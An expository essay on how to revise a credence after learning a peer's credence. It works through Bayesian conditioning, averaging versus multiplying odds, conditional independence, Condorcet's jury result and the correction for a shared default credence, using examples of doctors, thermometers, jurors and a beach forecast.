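# Updating on a peer's credence when each holds private signals

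## How another person's credence counts as evidence

Epistemologists and statisticians study how a person should revise her credence, or degree of belief, in a claim when she learns someone else's credence in it. Decision theorists worked on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s to find ways to combine the opinions of several experts. Philosophers came to it mostly through a debate about disagreement that took off in the 2000s. People in both fields have used the Bayesian approach, which treats another person's opinion as evidence like any other.

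Two colleagues, Ann and Ben, are estimating the probability that a bridge in their town will reopen by the end of the year. Ann puts it at 0.7 and Ben at 0.8. Both have read the council's published schedule. Ann has also talked to the contractor, and Ben has seen the repair budget. They tell each other their numbers and nothing else. What probability should each of them now assign?

The right update depends on what Ann and Ben each know about how the other reached their credence, as well as on the two numbers. The obvious answer is the midpoint, 0.75. But if the budget reveals much more than the contractor did, Ann may do better to adopt Ben's 0.8. There is also a case for both to finish above 0.8, since each has found separate grounds for thinking the bridge will open.

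### Credences, odds and signals

A person's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Ann's talk with the contractor is a private signal, which is evidence that only one of the two people has. The council's schedule is shared evidence, which both have already used in forming their credences.

Updating on evidence is easier to calculate with odds than with probabilities. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so Ann's credence of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7:3 and Ben's 0.8 to odds of 4:1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

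Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives a medical example. One patient in five is sick, so the odds of sickness are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, and the credence that the patient is sick from 0.2 to about 0.43. The patient is still more likely to be healthy, because the odds of sickness were low before the test.

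Using the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns this multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the patient starts at −1.39, the test adds 1.10, and the result is −0.29 (zero means even odds). Evidence of a given strength changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting credence, but how much it changes the credence itself depends on the starting point.

### Treating the report as evidence

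The general Bayesian rule for learning something is conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, a person who learns a fact drops to zero her credence in every possibility that the fact excludes, and scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. Ben's "0.8" is a fact that Ann has learned. So she should move to the probability that she already assigned to the claim on the supposition that Ben would report 0.8. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, write this as

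$$P^{+}(A) = P(A \mid Q(A) = q)$$

where $A$ is the claim, $P$ is Ann's credence before the conversation, $P^{+}$ her credence after it, and $q$ the number that Ben reports as his credence $Q(A)$. In odds form the same rule reads

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(\neg A)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(Q(A)=q \mid A)}{P(Q(A)=q \mid \neg A)}$$

Ben's number enters the right-hand side only as an event, something that he might or might not have said. Ann has to judge how likely that event was. Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, reduces her task to two questions: how probable is it that Ben would say what he did if the claim is true, and how probable is it if the claim is false? Her answers can take her almost anywhere. Starting from 0.7 and hearing 0.8, she gets:

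| Ann's likelihood ratio for Ben's report | New odds | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7:6 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 7:3 | 0.70 |
| 9/7 (about 1.29) | 3:1 | 0.75 |
| 12/7 (about 1.71) | 4:1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 7:1 | 0.875 |

The top row makes sense if Ann knows Ben as an incurable optimist who says 0.95 about nearly every project that does finish on time, because his 0.8 is then evidence against the claim. The midpoint is right for Ann only if her ratio happens to be about 1.29. To come down from 0.8 to the same midpoint, Ben has to treat Ann's 0.7 as evidence against the claim too, with a ratio of 3/4. He might have grounds for that, but it is a strange default, given that Ann also thinks the bridge will probably open.

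To work out the ratio for one yes-or-no claim and one peer who rounds to the nearest tenth, Ann needs two lists of eleven probabilities, which she could write down with some patience. The number of probabilities grows very fast as claims and peers are added. Easwaran and colleagues consider two claims, which can be true or false in four combinations. If Ben's credences come in multiples of 0.25, he can spread them over the four combinations in 35 ways, so Ann needs credences over 4 × 35 = 140 possibilities. With two peers who round to tenths, the count passes 300,000.

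Ann may also have nothing to put in the lists. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a professor from a distant city whom you have only just met. You may be willing to take her opinion as seriously as your own, but you can hardly have had beliefs beforehand about what she in particular would think. They still regard conditioning as the correct standard for anyone who has the necessary beliefs, but conclude that everyone else could use a shortcut.

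Mulligan would rather keep the Bayesian model and make it coarser. He recommends a formula from the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish, who showed in 1985 that under certain consistency conditions Ann can manage with two quantities per peer:

$$\text{new credence} = c + \lambda\,(q - \mu)$$

Here $c$ is Ann's old credence, $q$ is Ben's report, $\mu$ is the average report she expected from him, and $\lambda$ measures how much insight he adds to what she has. Suppose Ann's old credence is 0.7, Ben reports 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Her new credence is 0.75, the simple average, if she expected 0.7 from him, 0.85 if she expected 0.5, and 0.65 if she expected 0.9. A report equal to $\mu$ doesn't change her credence, because she had already allowed for it.

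"Expected" has to mean the average over all the reports she thought possible. The most likely report can still be informative. For example, a doctor who is fairly sure that a patient is sick would predict a positive test, but a positive result should make her more confident.

### Two thermometers

Ann also has to combine Ben's report with what she already knows. This is easy if their signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once you hold the truth of the claim fixed, learning one person's signal gives you no information about the other's. Signals that meet this condition can still be related when the truth of the claim is not held fixed.

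Writers in this literature often compare peers to thermometers. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two equally reliable ones that read 68 and 72 degrees, and takes it as obvious that neither owner should favour his own. To illustrate the point about independence, suppose a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and each of two thermometers shows the correct state 80% of the time, with errors independent of the other's.

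The two thermometers' readings are conditionally independent given the state of the room. If you know that the room is warm, the second thermometer has a 0.8 chance of showing "warm" whatever the first one shows. If you don't know the state of the room, you give the second thermometer a 0.5 chance of showing "warm" at first. After you see the first one show "warm", your probability that the room is warm is 0.8, so the chance that the second agrees is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The first reading changes what you expect from the second because both respond to the same room. Two observers who have never met will tend to agree for the same reason, so agreement alone is no sign that one has copied the other.

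Conditional independence lets you use a likelihood ratio without adjusting it for what you have already seen. A "warm" reading from the second thermometer has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, whether or not you have seen the first reading. If the second display were wired to the first sensor, its ratio would be 1 once you had read the first display, so it would add no evidence. If the two thermometers were separate but hung above the same radiator, the ratio would be somewhere between 1 and 4.

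Independence also depends on what you hold fixed. Ordinary thermometers with separate errors are independent given the exact temperature. They are not independent given only that the room is above 65 degrees, since both will read higher in a room at 80 than in a room at 66. Opinions on yes-or-no claims have the same problem. Ann and Ben could share no source and still both be responding to one hidden fact, such as the contractor being nearly bankrupt, which shows up in his conversation and in the budget.

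Mulligan describes a case with people instead of instruments, in which three professional gamblers have been equally good at picking winning horses. Two of them judge by how the horses look on the morning of the race, while the third runs a mathematical system on historical data. All three report 0.8 for the same horse. The first gambler should ignore the second's report, since she knew what he would say, but the third's should make her more confident. Mulligan supposes that she expected about 0.4 from the third gambler and gives him a $\lambda$ of 0.3, which raises her credence from 0.80 to 0.92. Two people can therefore be equally reliable even though their agreement should raise your confidence by very different amounts, and this point does not depend on the invented inputs. Mulligan also doubts that real people are ever completely independent, since jurors hear the same trial and philosophers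 go through much the same training.

### Who counts as a peer

Philosophers usually discuss these questions for "epistemic peers", and most use the term in a strong sense. Kelly describes two jurors, or two forecasters, who have the same evidence and arguments and are about equally reliable at assessing them. Easwaran and colleagues use a weaker sense, in which peers are people who have formed their opinions responsibly, on evidence and reasoning that probably differ from your own. The weaker sense fits Ann and Ben. A peer in this sense is someone whose credence you regard as reasonable and as reliable as your own, even if you have different evidence.

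What you can learn from a peer's credence depends on whether the two of you have the same evidence. If Ben had exactly Ann's evidence, his credence of 0.8 could only bear on whether she had weighed that evidence well, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. If Ben has private signals, his credence also partly reflects facts that Ann has never seen.

Easwaran and colleagues doubt that anyone can say clearly what "the same evidence" means. They imagine two chicken-sexers, people who have learned to tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how. Both look at the same chick, and one has credence 0.7 that it is male while the other has 0.9. They have the same sensory information, but for all they know they are responding to different cues.

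"Equally reliable" can also mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes being equally likely to judge a claim correctly from being equally likely to be right *if you disagree*. You may think that Taylor is as likely as you are to be right about whether global warming is happening, and still be 95% sure that if she denies it, she is the one who is wrong. Janice and Danny, in another example, are peers in both senses. When their answers to math problems have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%.

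The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has argued that private evidence can entitle a person to keep her view when a peer disagrees, since a peer who lacks her special insight has not shown that she misjudged anything. Richard Feldman's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is that the peer has private evidence too. In his example, two people with equally good eyesight look out at a university quad. One seems to see the dean standing there and the other sees nobody. Neither can share the experience with the other, and both should become much less sure. Feldman seems right. Ann already took her conversation with the contractor into account when she started from 0.7. To discount Ben's credence, she would need a reason to think her signal is better than his.

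### Averaging and the equal weight view

The best-known shortcut is averaging, in which each person moves to the mean of the reported credences or to the mean of their log-odds. The equal weight view supports this philosophically. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, states that view as giving a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. Kelly, who rejects the view, illustrates it with an agnostic who has credence 0.5 that God exists and an atheist who has credence 0.1. Under the view, both would move to 0.3.

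The standard case for giving a peer's credence equal weight is David Christensen's restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic calculate each diner's share of the same total, and one gets $43 and the other $45. It seems clear that each should now give the two figures about equal credence. But the friends have the same evidence and disagree because one of them made a mistake, so they are peers in the strong sense. The case does not show what to do when each person has evidence that the other lacks. The broader view that peers should move towards each other is still disputed. Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* defended it in 2025, after critics had declared it hopeless.

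Equal weight does not require averaging. For Easwaran and colleagues, the core of the view is symmetry, meaning that the result should not depend on which person held which credence. Their own rule, which multiplies the odds of the two reports, is as symmetrical as averaging. Elga's fuller formulation, quoted in Wilson's *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, uses a conditional probability and no average. On this formulation, when you learn of the disagreement, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have assigned, before thinking the question through, to being right in such a situation.

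Averaging with one peer at a time also makes the result depend on the order of meetings. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a person with credence 0.3 who meets peers with credences 0.5 and 0.8. She ends at 0.6 if she meets the peer at 0.5 first, at 0.525 if she meets the peer at 0.8 first, and at about 0.533 if she meets both together. Conditioning on the same two reports gives the same result in either order.

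The most important limit for Ann and Ben is that an average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers averaged. For any weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on Ann's credence, $0.7w + 0.8(1-w)$ stays between 0.7 and 0.8. Averaging the log-odds has the same limit, and with equal weights it gives about 0.753. Someone who averages therefore rules out 0.85 without considering what Ben saw in the budget. They would also keep two gamblers who both report 0.8 at exactly 0.8, even if one had studied the horses and the other the records.

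## Two doctors with independent evidence

Christensen's *Disagreement as Evidence* (2009) describes a doctor deciding what dose of a drug to give a patient. He feels very sure of his answer, but because he knows he sometimes makes mistakes, he lowers his credence that the dose is right slightly, to 0.97. He then asks an equally qualified colleague for an independent opinion. She also allows for her own mistakes and arrives at a credence of 0.96 for the same dose.

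If the doctor averages the two numbers, his confidence drops to 0.965, even though a second competent person has worked through the case separately and reached the same answer. Christensen thought that the doctor should become more confident.

Christensen generally favours large concessions to peers who disagree, and he saw no conflict between this verdict and giving the colleague's opinion equal weight. He relies on a principle he calls Independence, which requires you to set aside the reasoning behind your own belief when you judge how much another person's belief is worth. The doctor can easily do this because he knows his colleague's training and record, which would give him reason to take her opinion seriously whether or not she agreed with him.

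### Combining the two credences

Suppose that before looking into the case, both doctors would have given the dose a credence of 0.5, or odds of 1:1, based only on their shared evidence. This is their default credence. The first doctor then worked out the dose and ended at odds of 0.97/0.03, or about 32.3. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the default odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of what he found. Since the default odds are 1, the likelihood ratio is also about 32.3. By the same reasoning, his colleague's findings have a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.04 = 24.

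Call the two doctors' private signals $s_1$ and $s_2$, and let $D$ be the claim that the dose is right. If the signals are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratio for both together is the product of the separate ones:

$$\frac{P(s_1, s_2 \mid D)}{P(s_1, s_2 \mid \neg D)} = \frac{P(s_1 \mid D)}{P(s_1 \mid \neg D)} \times \frac{P(s_2 \mid D)}{P(s_2 \mid \neg D)} = \frac{0.97}{0.03} \times \frac{0.96}{0.04} = 776$$

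Odds of 776:1 correspond to a credence of 776/777, or about 0.9987. The chance that the dose is wrong has fallen from 3 or 4 in 100 to roughly 1 in 800. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy, meaning that the updated credence lies outside the range of the reported ones.

The first doctor needs to know only his colleague's credence, not the findings behind it. Many different findings could have brought her to 0.96, but if she reasons correctly from a default credence of 0.5, each of them has a likelihood ratio of 24.

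The correct calculation compares 0.97 × 0.96, for both doctors being right, with 0.03 × 0.04, for both being wrong, and gives a credence of about 0.9987 that the dose is right. It leaves out the combinations in which one doctor is right and the other wrong, because these are impossible once both have backed the same answer. It is easy to include them by mistake, by simply subtracting 0.03 × 0.04 from 1. The result, 0.9988, is close to the right answer only because both doctors' credences are so high. For two people who each report 0.5 because they know nothing, the same method gives 0.75 when the answer should still be 0.5.

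The yes-or-no framing may even understate how much the doctors have learned. A dose can be wrong in many ways, and two people who make separate mistakes will often end up with different wrong answers. If ten doses were equally likely at the start, and each doctor spreads the remaining doubt evenly over the other nine, the odds for the dose they both chose come to about 7,000:1. But some mistakes are much more common than others. If both doctors are liable to misplace the decimal point in the same way, most of this extra confidence disappears.

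The multiplication step needs conditional independence, which people often take for granted. Keynes (1978) blamed many of the most misleading fallacies in probability on using the simple multiplication rule where it does not apply. He also warned that talk of dependent "events" makes people look for one event causing another. Yet the two doctors could both have taken the dose from the same out-of-date table without influencing each other.

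A common source of error like this limits how confident the doctors should become when they agree. Suppose each doctor's doubt includes a 2% chance that the standard table is wrong for this patient, and the rest is doubt about their own slips. When they compare answers, they can almost rule out the slips, but they learn next to nothing about the table. Their credence should then be about 0.98, which is higher than either report but well below 0.9987.

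### The product-of-odds rule

Easwaran and colleagues turned this calculation into a general shortcut, which they named Upco, for "updating on the credences of others". If two peers report credences $p$ and $q$ in a claim $A$, both should move to

$$P^{+}(A) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

In odds form, the new odds are the odds of the two reports multiplied together:

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{1-P^{+}(A)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

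In log-odds, the rule is to add the two doctors' starting values, about 3.48 and 3.18 in natural logarithms, to get about 6.65. Someone who averages log-odds divides this sum by two, which puts the doctors back at a credence of 0.965. With a hundred peers, the sum is a hundred times the average.

The rule is a shortcut because the person using it does not have to decide how likely each possible report was. It gives the same result as full Bayesian conditioning for anyone whose expectations about her peer's report follow a certain pattern. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with a peer who rounds his credence to the nearest tenth, giving eleven possible reports. If the claim is true, the chances of the reports 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on are 0/55, 1/55, 2/55, up to 10/55 for a report of 1. (The whole numbers from 0 to 10 add up to 55.) If the claim is false, the chances are reversed, falling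 from 10/55 for a report of 0 to 0/55 for a report of 1.

| Peer's report | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/55 | 9/55 | 1/9 |
| 0.3 | 3/55 | 7/55 | 3/7 |
| 0.5 | 5/55 | 5/55 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8/55 | 2/55 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9/55 | 1/55 | 9 |

In every row, the likelihood ratio equals the odds of the report. For example, a report of 0.8 has odds of 4:1 and a likelihood ratio of 4. So a person with these expectations who conditions on the report will multiply her odds by her peer's odds, as the rule requires. For a peer who can report any number $q$ between 0 and 1, the matching expectations are a probability density of $2q$ if the claim is true and $2(1-q)$ if it is false.

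These expectations are odd if taken literally, since few people think that a colleague is ten times as likely to announce complete certainty in a truth as to give it a credence of 0.1. But the rule depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so you can multiply both by the same positive function of $q$, as long as each still integrates to 1. A cautious peer who nearly always says something close to 0.5 therefore fits the rule as well as a bold one, provided that his departures from 0.5 are in the right direction often enough. To use the rule, you have to believe that if you started from even odds and heard him say 0.8, the claim would turn out true 80% of the time.

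If you think your peer is overconfident, you can raise her odds to a power below 1 before multiplying. Suppose the first doctor gives his colleague an exponent of one half. Her odds of 24 then count as about 4.9, and he ends at about 0.994 instead of 0.9987. An exponent above 1 is more peculiar, as Easwaran and colleagues point out, because you are then treating her evidence as stronger than she thinks it is. For example, if you begin at 0.5 and your peer reports 0.8, an exponent of 2 takes you to 0.94.

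The formula is much older than the debate about peer disagreement. Easwaran and colleagues trace it to an 1857 article on testimony by the logician George Boole, for which the Royal Society of Edinburgh gave him its Keith Medal. In *Professor Kelland's Address on Delivering the Keith Medal to Professor Boole*, Kelland described one of Boole's two problems as combining two testimonies to a fact when the strength of each is known. He gave part of the credit to Bishop Terrot, who had published a solution two years earlier. He was guarded about Boole's own solution, which he thought would be valuable for refuting other people's theories even if its foundations proved unsound.

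In a paper read at the same meeting, Terrot complained that working out how far to believe a witness requires an accurate figure for how often he tells the truth, and that nobody knows his neighbours well enough to have one. That complaint is still relevant. More than a century later, Morris (1974, 1977) and Bordley (1982) defended broader multiplying rules in *Management Science*. They were working on how to merge several experts' opinions into one, rather than how each expert should revise her own.

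### Where multiplying and averaging part ways

The difference between the two methods depends heavily on which numbers the peers report.

| Reports | Average | Product of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.9987 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If one doctor's credence is 0.4 and the other's is 0.9, their odds are 2:3 and 9:1, which multiply to 6:1, or a credence of about 0.86. The first doctor moves nearly all the way to her peer's view and he hardly moves, even though the rule treats them identically. She has found weak evidence against the claim and he has found strong evidence for it, so their combined evidence still strongly supports it. Averaging would put them both at 0.65, which makes the claim only slightly more likely than not.

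A peer who reports 0.5 has no effect under the product rule, because his odds are 1. He may have found nothing, or a great deal that cancels out, but either way he has no net evidence to add. The person at 0.7 should therefore stay at 0.7. Averaging would bring her down to 0.6, even if the peer had never thought about the question. People who average can avoid this by giving such a peer a weight of zero, but then they have to choose new weights for every case.

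In Ann and Ben's bridge case, the product rule gives odds of 7/3 × 4, or a credence of about 0.90. This is correct only if the council's schedule, which both have read, would on its own have given them a credence of 0.5.

When one peer reports $p$ and the other $1-p$, the two methods both give 0.5, as does any other rule that treats the peers alike and treats a claim and its negation alike. Suppose such a rule gives the claim a credence of $r$ when the reports are 0.8 and 0.2. The peers' credences in the negation are 0.2 and 0.8, the same numbers in reverse order, so the rule must also give the negation $r$. The two credences must add up to 1, so $r$ is 0.5.

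Averaging and multiplying give the same result when two peers are equally confident of opposite answers. Easwaran and colleagues think that this coincidence misled people. Philosophers writing about disagreement tend to choose such cases, like that of two spectators who each think a different horse won. The obvious verdict is to go to the middle, which supports both methods equally, but it is natural to conclude from it that equal weight means averaging. The coincidence can also occur when the peers have different evidence. Eder's *Disagreement in a Group* quotes an example of Richard Feldman's in which one detective has evidence against a suspect called Lefty and another has evidence against Righty. If exactly one of the two is guilty, and each detective is 90% sure of his own suspect, both methods give a credence of 0.5 in each suspect's guilt. To tell the methods apart, you need peers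 who lean the same way, or who lean in opposite directions by different amounts.

Multiplying is also more sensitive than averaging to careless extreme numbers. If the second doctor says 0.999 when she should have said 0.96, her odds go from 24 to 999, and the combined odds rise by a factor of more than 40. The average rises by only about 0.02. A peer who reports exactly 0 or 1 overrules everyone who is less than certain, and if one peer reports 0 and another 1, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

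### Meeting peers one at a time

When the person at 0.3 met peers at 0.5 and 0.8 and averaged with each in turn, the result depended on the order of the meetings, because the second average gives half the weight to the peer she met last and a quarter each to her own opinion and the first peer's. Stewart Cohen proposed that she keep averaging over everyone she has met so far. Easwaran and colleagues object that she would then have to remember, for every claim she has a view on, how many people have contributed to that view.

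If she multiplies the odds, she gets 3/7 × 1 × 4 = 12/7, a credence of about 0.63, whatever order she meets the peers in. Meeting the peer at 0.5 doesn't change her credence, because that peer's odds are 1. It does matter whether the peers have already compared notes, because their opinions are then no longer independent.

Averaging also gives different results depending on when ordinary evidence arrives. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who are about to see two coins tossed. One gives each coin a 1/3 chance of heads, the other gives each a 2/3 chance, and both think the tosses are independent. If the first person averages their credences over the four possible results, two heads and two tails get 5/18 each, and the two mixed results get 4/18 each. After she sees the first coin land heads, her credence in heads on the second is 5/9. But if she sees the first coin land heads before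 she hears her peer's opinion, her credence in heads on the second is still 1/3, his is 2/3, and the average is 1/2.

Multiplying gives 1/4 to each of the four results, so her credence in heads on the second toss is 1/2 in either order. It also keeps the two tosses independent, as both people thought they were. But multiplying only works if it counts each piece of evidence once. If both doctors had read the same lab result before reporting, multiplying their odds would count that result twice.

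### Juries

The product rule also connects the doctors to a result about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more reliable than any one juror. With three jurors who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Easwaran and colleagues represent a vote for a claim as a credence of 0.8 and a vote against it as a credence of 0.2. Each vote for the claim multiplies the odds by 4 and each vote against divides them by 4, so with $m$ votes for and $n$ against, the odds are $4^{m-n}$. A 2–1 vote therefore gives a credence of 0.8, and a 3–0 vote gives odds of 64:1, or a credence of about 0.985. Votes are split in 48% of cases and unanimous in 52%, and the average over both is Condorcet's 89.6%. The majority's extra reliability comes from the unanimous juries,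 since a split jury is no more reliable than a single juror.

Only the difference between the number of votes on each side matters in this formula. The odds are about a million to one whether ten jurors all vote for the claim or 1,010 vote for it and 1,000 against. Averaging gives 0.8 for the unanimous ten and about 0.50 for the larger jury. Easwaran and colleagues accept that many people find the equivalence hard to believe, but defend it as correct if the jurors are independent.

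The result depends heavily on that condition, and there is good reason to doubt that the larger jury meets it. If 2,010 independent jurors were each right 80% of the time, about 1,600 of them should agree. A 1,010–1,000 split is more than 30 standard deviations away from that. Anyone who saw such a vote should conclude that the jurors were not independent, or were much less reliable, and should stop using the formula. People who refuse to be a million to one confident after a nearly tied vote have probably noticed this, even if they couldn't put it into numbers.

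### Should a compromise stay within the range?

Some philosophers think the doctor's increase in confidence is a mistake. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler defend what they call the Reasonable Range Principle. If the lowest credence among the peers is $x$ and the highest is $y$, the credence that resolves their disagreement should lie between $x$ and $y$, inclusive. They argue that someone who goes outside this range adopts a view that none of her peers considers reasonable.

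They motivate the principle with two forecasters who give rain in Riga credences of 0.8 and 0.9. The forecasters would be foolish to respond to their disagreement by retreating to 0.5, since both think rain is much more likely than not. This seems right, but it only shows that they shouldn't go below the range, and leaves open whether they could go above it.

Elkin and Wheeler also attack the doctors case directly. The colleague is slightly less confident than the first doctor that the dose is right. They call it absurd for the first doctor to infer from her greater worry about an error that an error is less likely than he thought, unless he believes that her judgment is biased away from the truth in a way that his own is not.

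The mistake in this argument is to compare her number with his. He should compare how likely she was to say 0.96 if the dose is right with how likely she was to say it if the dose is wrong. Suppose a patient tests positive on a very accurate test, and then positive again on a separate test that is slightly less accurate. The second result makes the diagnosis more secure, even though the second test is weaker. Similarly, as long as the doctor thinks his colleague was more likely to say 0.96 about a right dose than about a wrong one, his credence must go up, whatever it was before. This assumption is weaker than the one the product rule needs, so he could doubt the exact figure of 0.9987 and still be sure that 0.965 is too low.

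Her 0.96 was her credence given what she knew before hearing from him, so he also does not have to think it was unreasonable or biased. Once she hears from him, she should move to 0.9987 as well. Neither doctor, therefore, has considered and rejected a credence outside the range.

Elkin and Wheeler have a stronger case for the peers they define at the start of their paper, who have the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning. Suppose that both doctors have read the same trial, in which the dose was right for about 97% of patients, and know nothing else. The first doctor then learns almost nothing new about this patient from the colleague's 0.96, and multiplying the odds would count the trial twice. But Christensen's doctor is worried about his own mistakes. Two people can work from the same chart and still make mistakes independently, in which case each calculation is a check on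 the other. So the principle can fail even for peers with the same evidence, if they are uncertain because each may have made a mistake.

The principle has consequences that are very hard to accept if it is applied to peers in general. If the colleague had also reported 0.97, the range would be a single point, and the doctor would have to stay there even after a hundred more doctors had separately reached 0.97. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner proposed in 1983 that a rule for combining opinions should preserve any probability on which everyone agrees. Easwaran and colleagues reply that a person who follows such a rule can never treat a peer's agreement as evidence. In their example, two friends can't remember whether Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay or Paraguay, and each has a credence of 0.6 that it is Uruguay. If they reached this credence separately, it would be strange for them to learn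 nothing from having the same hunch, and the product rule moves them to about 0.69.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two people who share the same credence in one answer can be wrong to keep it, even if neither has any special evidence about that answer. In another of their examples, two spectators watch a race between horses A, B and C. Each has separate, strong evidence that B beat C, and each has a credence of 1/3 in A, nearly 2/3 in B and almost nothing in C. When they compare credences, both should become more confident in B. Since they have almost no credence in C, the increase has to come from A. The product rule, applied to each horse, gives roughly 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Under the Reasonable Range Principle, A must stay at 1/3, and B can hardly change either.

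Elkin and Wheeler's second principle is that if all the peers regard one fact as irrelevant to another, it should also be irrelevant in their compromise. The product rule does better on this principle than averaging does. In their example, one forecaster has a credence of 0.4 in rain tomorrow and 0.2 in a biased coin landing heads today. The other has 0.55 and 0.6. Both think the coin is irrelevant to the weather. If they average their credences over the four combinations, they will give rain a credence of about 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.45 after seeing tails, so they ought to pay to learn how the coin landed. (Neither believes that heads is a sign that the second forecaster is better at forecasting in general, which could justify the difference.) Multiplying over the same four combinations gives rain a credence of about 0.45 however the coin lands. Easwaran and colleagues prove that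 multiplying preserves independence whenever the peers agree that two whole questions are independent, although it can fail to do so for single answers within a longer list.

Elkin and Wheeler propose representing the outcome as a set of probability functions rather than a single number. Eder's method is for groups that need a compromise to act on, which the members don't have to adopt as their personal credences. It combines the members' total evidence and their ways of reasoning from it, and only then derives a credence. She and a co-author rejected synergy in a 2014 version of the method, but she later allowed for it, and she lists its absence as one of the two main challenges to weighted averaging. Her method requires people to disclose their evidence, so it doesn't depend on guessing what lies behind a bare number, but the two doctors have told each other only 0.97 and 0.96.

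## A beach forecast and what everyone already knew

In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, three friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach next Saturday. They all know that about 80% of days there are sunny, so before checking anything, each would have a credence of 0.8 that Saturday will be sunny. If two of them share their credences at this point, neither has learned anything about Saturday's weather, so both should stay at 0.8. The product rule suited the two doctors because their default credence was 0.5, but here it counts the 80% base rate twice, multiplying odds of 4:1 by 4:1 to give a credence of 0.94.

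### Dividing out the default

Call the odds of the default credence $O_0$. If the first friend finds a private signal with likelihood ratio $L_1$, Bayes' rule takes her to odds of $O_1 = O_0 L_1$, and these are what she reports. The second friend reports $O_2 = O_0 L_2$. If their signals are conditionally independent, someone who had both would hold odds of $O_0 L_1 L_2$. The friends haven't told each other their likelihood ratios, but they can recover them by dividing each report by the default odds:

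$$O_{\text{new}} = O_0 \times \frac{O_1}{O_0} \times \frac{O_2}{O_0} = \frac{O_1 O_2}{O_0}$$

With $n$ people, the same steps give

$$O_{\text{new}} = \frac{O_1 O_2 \cdots O_n}{O_0^{\,n-1}}$$

Multiplying $n$ reports counts the default $n$ times. It should count only once, so you have to divide by it $n-1$ times.

At the beach, the default odds of sun are 4. Two reports of 0.8 now give 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, so both friends stay at 0.8. If both say 0.9, each has found evidence favoring sun, and the new odds are 9 × 9 / 4 = 20.25, a credence of about 0.95. If both say 0.7, their odds are 7:3 and the rule gives (7/3)² / 4, or about 1.36. Their credence falls to about 0.58, although both thought sun was much more likely than not, because each had found a separate reason to expect worse weather than usual.

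Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derived the same formula when he asked what a group should believe if you treat it as a single Bayesian agent. He begins with a group whose members all give a hypothesis 70%, and points out that you can't say what the group should believe until you know what credences the members started with. As with the two doctors, the private evidence itself drops out of the derivation, which is useful because people often can't describe their evidence. One of his jurors has noticed a suspicious smile on the defendant's face, which the others might not have recognised as suspicious. Under Dietrich's rule, the juror only has to report two numbers, his present credence and the one he would have on the shared evidence alone.

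The formula fits people who meet, pool what they know, agree on a default, and then gather evidence separately. Anything they both learn afterwards has to go into the default too. If both friends say 0.9 only because they read the same weather report, the default and the formula's answer are both 0.9.

### Good news and bad news

Suppose two of the friends also wonder whether there will be a thunderstorm on Saturday, and that storms come on one day in twenty. The default credence is 0.05, or odds of 1:19. One friend reports 0.1 and the other 0.2, so their odds are 1:9 and 1:4. The rule gives

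$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{4} \times 19 = \frac{19}{36}$$

which is a credence of about 0.35. Averaging gives 0.15. The product rule without the correction gives about 0.03, less than either friend started with, because it treats any report below 0.5 as evidence against a storm. In fact both friends have found evidence for one. The first friend's signal has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 and the second's about 4.75, so together they make the odds of a storm ten times higher.

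You should therefore raise your credence if the other person's report is above the default, and lower it if the report is below. If both reports are above the default, your new credence should be higher than both, and if both are below, it should be lower than both. If the default lies between the two reports, your new credence should also lie between them.

Ann and Ben's credences of 0.7 and 0.8 that the bridge will reopen can therefore lead almost anywhere, depending on what the council's schedule alone would have led them to believe:

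| Default credence from the schedule | Combined credence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.757 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 |

If the default was 0.7, Ann's report adds no information, so both should adopt Ben's number. If it was 0.8, both should adopt Ann's. The simple average is right only if the default was about 0.757.

If the reports stay fixed, a more promising schedule lowers the final credence. Dietrich explains that raising the default then implies that each person's private evidence was weaker, or pointed the other way. With two people, this takes away more support for the claim than the higher default adds.

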